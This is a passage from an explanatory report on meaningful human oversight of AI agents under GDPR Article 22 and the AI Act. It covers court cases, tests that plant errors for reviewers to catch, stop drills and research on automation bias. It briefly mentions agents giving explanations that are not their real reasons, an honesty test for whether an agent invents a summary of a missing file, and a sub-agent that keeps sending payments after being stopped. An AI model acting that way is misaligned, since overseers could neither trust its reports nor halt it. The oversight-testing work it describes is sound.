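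The hospital can't be fined for breaking Article 14 or 26 until December 2027. But it already has to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement.

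## When is human involvement meaningful under EU data protection law?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. It applies whatever the technology, from a simple scoring formula to an AI agent. An organisation can't avoid it just by having an employee click "approve".

### What Article 22 prohibits

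The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) sets out three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's reliability or performance at work.

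The GDPR's introductory text gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. Stopping a family's benefits would also qualify. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices normally falls outside the rule, because it makes no such decisions about individuals.

The CJEU reads the right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

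- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, the CJEU expects that law to provide the same safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

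Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in a decision before it is made. If nobody does and an exception allows the automated decision, a person may have to reconsider it afterwards.

### Where the word "meaningful" comes from

The GDPR uses the word "meaningful" for the information people can ask for about an automated decision, which includes "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 doesn't use the word for human involvement. The AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system.

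EU data protection law does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The requirement that human involvement be meaningful comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 and from court rulings. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's comment on a case about Uber drivers, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

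Suppose a bank's AI agent reads a loan application, checks the applicant's accounts and drafts a refusal. A loan officer confirms it ten seconds later. She has years of experience in lending, and the bank allows her to approve the loan despite the draft, so she has both competence and authority. But her screen shows only a name, a score of 41 and the word "refuse". The score is low because of a debt that the applicant repaid last month, and the proof is on page six of the bank statements. She can't have considered that proof in ten seconds, so the refusal probably counts as solely automated.

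The test sets no minimum time. Ten seconds could be enough if the applicant is 16 and the officer only needs to check a date of birth. In most other cases, a review that short is strong evidence that the officer considered very little.

The bank must also be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. If it refuses 300 applications a day, reviewing them takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each, or 25 hours at five minutes each. A bank that sets aside only 50 minutes will struggle to show that anyone considered the relevant data.

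### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the basis of that information, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

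According to the German court that referred the case to the CJEU, banks refused a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The CJEU held that if a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

Otherwise the law would have a gap. SCHUFA could claim that it had only prepared the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

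Under the ruling, a company in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided one, because that law regulated how others use a score but not how a company produces it.

The judgment doesn't set a percentage above which a score becomes a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. If lenders often disregarded a score, producing it might not count as a decision.

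The ruling matters for agents when one company's agent assesses people and another company acts on the result. Suppose a recruitment agency's agent scores nurses for a hospital, and the hospital rejects almost everyone below 60. The agency may then be making automated decisions, even though it never rejects anyone itself. If the hospital runs the agent itself, the main question is whether its recruiter takes a real part in the rejections.

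### Explaining the decision to the person affected

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it was based on. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

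The CJEU ruled on the case in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". Just handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could also help.

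If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The words "actually applied" create a problem for agents built on language models, because the reasons they state may not be the real ones. The bank could rerun a refused loan application with one fact changed instead of asking its agent for an explanation. If the agent consistently refuses an applicant with an income of €1,800 a month but accepts the same application with €2,100, the bank can tell the applicant that the agent would have accepted the higher income. The bank would need to run both versions several times, because a language model's answers can vary.

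### How a court examined Uber's human review

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies had made decisions about them. Their right to an explanation depended partly on whether those decisions were automated.

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that a risk team in Kraków manually investigated each case after a signal of possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". The summary also mentions a lack of examples or figures on what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

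Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes this as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. According to BDK Advokati, the court ruled that Uber had wrongly rejected three drivers' requests, but found insufficient evidence for a fourth driver.

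In a second Uber case, drivers asked about the systems that match them with passengers, set prices and calculate average ratings. In the Ola case, drivers asked about the allocation of rides, their "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score". The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions, so Article 22 can apply to routine management as well as to dismissals.

Uber lost on this point because it hadn't shown that the team in Kraków did more than approve every deactivation without looking. The court did not establish that the team actually worked that way. A company in the same position would need records of what its reviewers read, whether they contacted the driver and how often they cleared someone. A low clearance rate alone wouldn't prove that the reviews were symbolic, but without any figures the company can offer little beyond its own claim that they weren't.

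### Assumptions about the person who reviews

The EDPS paper on human oversight expressly offers no legal interpretation, but it defines oversight as "meaningful" when it actively improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and as "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Better decisions usually lead to better outcomes, so these definitions overlap heavily and are little help in distinguishing what the two laws require.

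The paper is more useful for the twelve common assumptions about oversight that it rejects. Its cases from Australia, Poland and elsewhere show that reviewers may lack the authority or the right incentives. Others concern the reviewer's judgement:

| Assumption | Evidence against it in the EDPS paper |
|---|---|
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police officers in Durham, England, made the final decisions on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed an algorithm's risk scores |
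| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | 27 radiologists became significantly less accurate at reading mammograms when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to worse choices of antidepressants |
| The system will hand difficult cases to a person | A UK health chatbot failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |

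The first assumption matters most for Article 22. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and to apply effective oversight. This presumption would cover the loan officer even though she formally makes the decision. However, the EDPS is only recommending it, and it doesn't change the legal test.

The study of clinicians also complicates the duty to explain, because a short, clear explanation may help an applicant contest a refusal but make the bank's reviewer too trusting. The bank could show the explanation to the applicant and have the reviewer look at the documents before seeing it.

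The organisational measures the EDPS asks for include enough time for each review, depending on the task. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. As a warning, its paper describes social media moderators who have to assess distressing posts within seconds, often without psychological support.

The EDPS also wants organisations to give staff stable contracts and healthy working hours, and to protect those who override the system. Training should include examples of the system's failures and criteria for cases that call for judgement. After a mistake, the organisation should investigate the procedures and the number of alerts as well as the reviewer's conduct.

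These recommendations are sensible, but the paper supports them mostly with individual cases. It doesn't measure how much each one improves oversight or give a minimum review time. Reviewing a complicated loan in ten seconds would clearly go against its advice, but a bank that allows three minutes can't tell from the paper whether that is enough.

### Taking part in a decision or overseeing a system

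The GDPR and the AI Act can both apply to the same agent, but they ask different questions about it.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did a person take a real part in this decision? | Can people effectively oversee this system? |
| What it covers | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | High-risk AI systems |
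| Who has the duty | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider and the deployer |
| What the affected person can demand | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | These articles give them no right to a review |

The hospital sends 240 rejections at 6 p.m. unless its recruiter intervenes. The AI Act allows a person to monitor a system without approving each decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, the rejections the recruiter never opens are probably solely automated, so the hospital needs an exception. It would struggle to justify automation as necessary to enter into contracts with the ten nurses it hires, because people can read 300 applications.

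An organisation can also comply with the GDPR and still have a problem under the AI Act. Suppose the loan officer spends 20 minutes on every file and often disagrees with the agent. Article 22 wouldn't apply to her decisions. But if nobody can halt the agent when it starts misreading bank statements, its provider has probably failed to meet Article 14.

Baum and Laux argue that a capable monitor may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require, because the person present may approve everything without thinking.

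Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who confirms each refusal in ten seconds might catch three of the mistakes. A capable monitor notices that 30 of the mistakes involve foreign diplomas and holds those 30 letters. The monitor protects ten times as many people as the reviewer, despite taking no part in most of the decisions.

This comparison is between a good monitor and a bad reviewer, though. A reviewer who approves everything unread fails the regulators' test, so the fairer comparison is with someone who considers each case properly. Baum and Laux say only that a well-implemented monitoring arrangement "may" protect people better, and they don't measure the two approaches against each other. Their argument is strongest where an organisation lacks the resources to review every case properly.

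The main objection is that the other 20 applicants lose an individual hearing. The mistakes in their cases have nothing in common, so the monitor sees no pattern. One of them might be able to explain a gap in her employment that the agent treated as a sign of unreliability. Even if an explanation doesn't change the result, giving it to someone with the power to change the result has value.

Checking a sample of decisions doesn't answer this objection. The EDPS warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, with no immediate way to correct them.

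Organisations can combine monitoring with a hearing for anyone who asks. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants request a review and each review takes half an hour, the organisation needs 50 hours. Giving all 1,000 just five minutes each would take 83 hours. But people have to know they can ask. If only half of the remaining 20 wrongly refused applicants do, ten wrong refusals stand. The organisation should explain the right in the refusal letter. When a mistake would do immediate harm, such as cutting off a family's only income, a person should still review the case before the decision.

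### Proposed changes to Article 22

According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) says the EU separated the AI Act changes from this proposal because deadlines were approaching. The amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules therefore didn't change Article 22 of the GDPR.

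According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The hospital could then rely on the contract exception more easily, because people's ability to read 300 applications would matter less. More applicants would depend on asking for human intervention after a rejection.

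The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, discussed a different version in early 2026. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that a draft compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The proposal had not become law by spring 2026, and the final text may differ from any Council draft.

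## How can oversight be tested, and what follows if it fails?

An organisation can test its oversight by checking whether overseers catch mistakes it already knows about, and by having them stop a running agent. Without such tests, it may be able to describe its human reviewers but not show what they achieve, as was the case for Uber in Amsterdam.

### Why procedures and override rates aren't enough

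The benefits office's manual, training certificates and approval log could all look exactly the same if nobody had opened a single file.

Override rates show how often people disagree with a system, but not whether they were right. A low rate may mean that the system is good or, as in the Polish employment offices, that managers discourage changes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight. By that standard, oversight would look meaningful in several parts of the United States where judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial. Those judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

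### What to measure

Suppose a case worker reviews 600 drafts over ten days. The office has planted mistakes in 20 of them, and the other 580 are correct.

| Measure | What it shows | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of wrong drafts she rejects | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| False alarms | The share of correct drafts she rejects | 29 of 580 (5%) |
| Time to intervention | How long she takes to object once the draft appears | 6 minutes on average |
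| Success of the intervention | Whether her objection would have stopped the letter | 15 of 18 |

Three letters would have gone out despite her objections, perhaps because the agent had already passed them to the mailroom. So although she caught 18 of the 20 mistakes (90%), the oversight prevented only 15 (75%).

The most important measure is how much harm the system causes with the overseer compared to without one. The office can't let the agent send decisions unsupervised just to measure this, but it can keep the agent's original drafts and ask independent experts to judge the drafts and the final decisions, without telling the experts which is which.

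Suppose the experts find that 30 of another 600 drafts were wrong. The case worker corrected 18 of them but missed 12, and she changed six correct drafts into wrong decisions, so 18 final decisions were wrong. She caught 60% of the agent's mistakes, but her review reduced the total number of mistakes by only 40%. If the six new mistakes each cut off a family's income and the 18 she corrected were small underpayments, her review may have increased the harm.

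### A test with planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Unlike AESIA's forced error mode, such a test can run during normal work. The benefits office could organise it as follows:

1. Choose the mistakes and the pass mark. The office includes mistakes the agent has really made, such as the one about seasonal wages, and rarer ones that would do serious harm. It writes down what catch rate it needs and what it will do if the result is lower.
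2. Make the cases realistic. Staff copy closed files, change the personal details and put one mistake in each draft. The file must also contain the proof that the draft is wrong. A colleague with plenty of time then tries to find the mistake, because a case nobody could solve would say nothing about the case worker.
3. Keep the details secret. Case workers know that the office runs such tests, but not when or with which mistakes. Someone outside the team adds two planted drafts to each day's 60 files.
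4. Prevent real harm. The software recognises a planted draft by a hidden label and discards the decision, so no letter goes out. The office checks this first by approving several planted drafts on purpose.
5. Follow each objection to its end. The office records how long the case worker took, which documents she opened and whether her objection would have held the letter.
6. Share the results. She finds out what she missed, and the office works out why.

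Planting more mistakes provides data faster, but makes the test less realistic and harder to keep secret. If the agent normally makes one mistake in 200 drafts, two planted mistakes a day make errors more than six times as common as usual. That may keep the case worker more alert and raise her catch rate above its usual level.

The test can also be unfair to staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer might reuse the data to evaluate performance. Staff may also start working to improve their scores. If the case worker's bonus depends on catching planted errors, she might learn to recognise copied files, or reject everything doubtful and cause more false alarms.

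A missed error should therefore lead to a break, a rotation or more training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Whoever arranges the training needs to know who missed the error, but the manager who decides on promotions doesn't. The office should also stop counting the two planted files towards the daily target, so the test doesn't leave her less time for real applicants.

The same method can test the agent's honesty. The office could delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent reports that the file is missing or invents a summary.

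### What 18 out of 20 shows

A case worker who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 90% in the test, but her usual rate could be quite different. The simplest way to calculate a 95% confidence interval gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.9), n is the number of trials (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.996 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 70% to 97%, so she might miss anywhere from one error in 33 to almost one in three.

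A perfect score on 60 planted errors doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 5%. If she really misses 5% of errors, the chance that she catches 60 in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score is three divided by the number of trials. To show that she misses no more than 1%, she would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row, which would take 150 working days at two a day.

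These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble her normal work. If all 60 errors involve seasonal wages, a perfect score is weak evidence of how she would handle a forged document. Combining results from several case workers gives a larger sample but can hide one who misses almost everything.

### A stop drill

Planted errors test whether the overseer recognises a problem. A stop drill tests whether she can bring the agent to a safe state. For the invoice agent, the company could use a copy of its accounting system and a simulated bank. It introduces a fault, such as a list with duplicate invoices, and lets the agent send three payments a minute. An invented result might look like this:

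| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The first duplicate payment leaves |
| 10:04 | The clerk notices the problem |
| 10:06 | She presses the stop button |
| 10:09 | The last payment leaves, because a sub-agent had kept running |
| 10:41 | She knows the status of every payment, and nothing can restart by itself |

In the drill, the main agent stopped at 10:06, but the sub-agent sent nine more payments, and it took 41 minutes from the first duplicate to reach a safe state. A test of the button alone might have recorded an instant success because the main agent stopped. A better alarm could save up to four minutes, and a stop signal that reaches sub-agents would prevent the last nine payments.

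The company should vary the conditions. In one drill the clerk might have only her phone, as Summer Yue did at first. In another she might be on holiday, so her deputy has to find the button. The company should also repeat the drill after changing the agent's software or its access to other systems.

Drills take more effort than planted errors, so a company will run few of them. If a stop procedure works in five out of five drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same reasoning as before. Five successful drills are much better than not testing the procedure, but a company that could lose millions in a few minutes needs a second way to stop the agent.

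### Checklists or experiments?

Regulators face the same choice between looking at documents and watching people work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect future tests under the AI Act to fall between simple checklists and experiments. The table applies their distinction to four requirements and adds some examples.

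| Requirement | Checklist question | Empirical test | Difficulty of the empirical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Has anyone told the overseer about it? | Does she reject planted wrong outputs? | She may be aware of the bias and still miss errors |
| Understanding the system's limits | Has she completed the training? | Can she predict which cases the agent will get wrong? | Nobody has defined how much understanding is enough |
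| Ability to stop the system | Is there a stop button? | How long does it take to reach a safe state? | A safe state differs from one system to another |
| Protection against discrimination | Is there a fairness policy? | Does she notice unfair decisions? | Definitions of fairness can conflict |

A checklist is cheap, and a small firm can complete it without hiring a psychologist. But an organisation can satisfy every item and still have overseers who detect no problems. Checklists are also never complete, since one could always add another question about the overseer's skills or how long a shift may last.

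Experiments show whether oversight works, but they need time, money and people who know how to design them. Results from a bank, for example, may not apply to a hospital. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments, such as whether each software update or change of staff requires a new one.

Langer and colleagues warn that vague standards may lead small businesses to avoid useful AI systems because they can't tell whether they would comply. They also warn that other organisations may claim after an incident that whatever they did was the best possible oversight. A written pass mark makes that claim harder to defend.

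Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment only where the checklist gives no clear answer. This saves money but could miss the worst cases, because a checklist may give a clear answer when the paperwork is good but the review is poor. It would be safer to choose cases for experiments by how much harm a missed mistake could do. The paper doesn't test either approach, and the draft standard prEN 18229-3 may still settle some of the details.

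### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that even well-meant policies of this kind can do harm.

He starts from the claim that people often can't do what these policies ask of them. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Governments also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is a general reason to expect oversight to fail.

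Green also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing. The court was concerned that the scores could be wrong or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. If judges can't reliably recognise a bad score, relying on their discretion reassures the public without solving the problem.

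Oversight also shifts blame from the people who build and choose a system to the people who oversee it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the human investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

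He concludes that institutions should have to prove that oversight works before they deploy a system. They would test the oversight first in the laboratory with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the system, and keep monitoring it after deployment. They would also publish their justification and have the public or an elected body approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

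The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to establish than the claim that people miss errors. Green supports the first claim with cases, but these can't show how often governments would have rejected a system if they had been unable to promise human oversight. His definition of oversight also covers only a person's judgement when a particular decision is made, so his argument doesn't apply to analysts who look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

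But the demand for proof is justified even if human oversight sometimes works. If overseers catch most errors in some offices and very few in others, an office that hasn't tested its own overseers doesn't know which group it is in.

### Does a person improve on the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

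The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison matters more for oversight because it can show when a person makes a good system worse.

When the AI was better at the task than the person, adding the person lowered performance compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when the person was better, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46).

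In one of the experiments, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. But in identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Later experiments with generative AI have found the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

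The newer analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments. It also found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, while the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations.

Both analyses measure average performance rather than directly measuring whether oversight prevents harm. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten harmless answers but stops one disaster could therefore look like a failure. Most of the tasks were also quite different from supervising an agent that sends payments. The findings are a good reason to compare the benefits agent with and without its case worker, but they can't predict the result.

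### Replies to Green

Human oversight does sometimes work, and Green doesn't claim otherwise. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite similar successes and describe the research as mixed.

Better design can help too. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without asking. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, restricting people's choices this way made the joint decisions more accurate. Green agrees that design can improve oversight, but he says how much is an open empirical question and doubts that it can remove the problem completely.

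The third reply is that partial protection may be better than none. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and a person who stops three of ten harmful decisions has helped three people. Green also doesn't want governments to simply remove human oversight.

An overseer who stops only some harmful decisions may reduce or increase harm, depending on how the organisation responds to having her. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful decisions a month and she stops three, leaving seven. If her presence reassures the manager enough to double the agent's workload, the agent would make 20 harmful decisions and she would stop six at the same catch rate, leaving 14. If the manager would not have used the agent at all without an overseer, her presence has increased the agent's unstopped harmful decisions from zero to seven, although the people who would otherwise have done the work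 also make mistakes.

### What to do after a failed test

Suppose the benefits office set a pass mark of 80% and its case worker caught only eight of 20 planted errors. The Wilson interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. The office first needs to know why she missed the other 12. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether she interprets it correctly.

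The records might show that in seven cases she ran out of time and never opened the wage statements. In three, the screen hid the assumption about wages, and in two she saw the problem but misunderstood the rule. Training would help only with the last two, so even if it worked perfectly, she would have caught ten of 20.

| Option | When it fits | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the review | The overseer can recognise the mistake with better evidence or training | The new design may fail too |
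| Narrow the agent's permissions | A few kinds of action cause most of the harm | People have to do those actions themselves |
| Slow the agent down | The overseer does well when she has enough time | Applicants wait longer, or the office needs more staff |
| Automate part of the check | Software can recognise the mistake by a clear rule | The software misses mistakes that nobody anticipated |
| Do not deploy | The remaining harm is unacceptable | The office loses the agent's benefits |

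Narrowing permissions is the quickest way to limit harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying closer attention. The office could let the agent draft every decision but stop it from sending letters that end a family's benefits. It could also slow the agent to 30 files a day, which would give the case worker 15 minutes per file instead of seven and a half.

Checking for the mistake about wages is a good candidate for automation. Software can compare the agent's income figure with the tax office's for every applicant and hold any draft where they differ. The case worker can then spend her time on questions that need judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason to leave a job. The next test would have to use mistakes that the software doesn't catch, since the others would never reach her.

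After any of these changes, the office has to test again. It should use new planted errors and decide beforehand how many trials to run, because if it keeps adjusting the review and retesting until she passes once, the pass may be luck.

The agent may instead do well alone, with the reviewer making its decisions worse. Green would accept mainly automated decisions where a trustworthy system follows clear rules and the case needs little discretion. For a high-risk system, however, the AI Act still requires human oversight, so the office can't remove the reviewer. It could have her review only the cases where she improves the result and monitor the rest for patterns.

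The right choice is not to deploy the agent if serious mistakes would still get through and nobody could reverse them. Green argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without many human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He would also reject some uses, such as police facial recognition, however well the oversight works, because a more accurate system can still be unjust.

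If the benefits office gives up the agent, people will decide all the applications again. People misread wage statements too, and applicants may have to wait longer for their money. Before deciding whether to give up the agent, the office should therefore give some of the planted cases to case workers who don't see a draft, and compare their mistakes with those that remain when the agent and its overseer work together.
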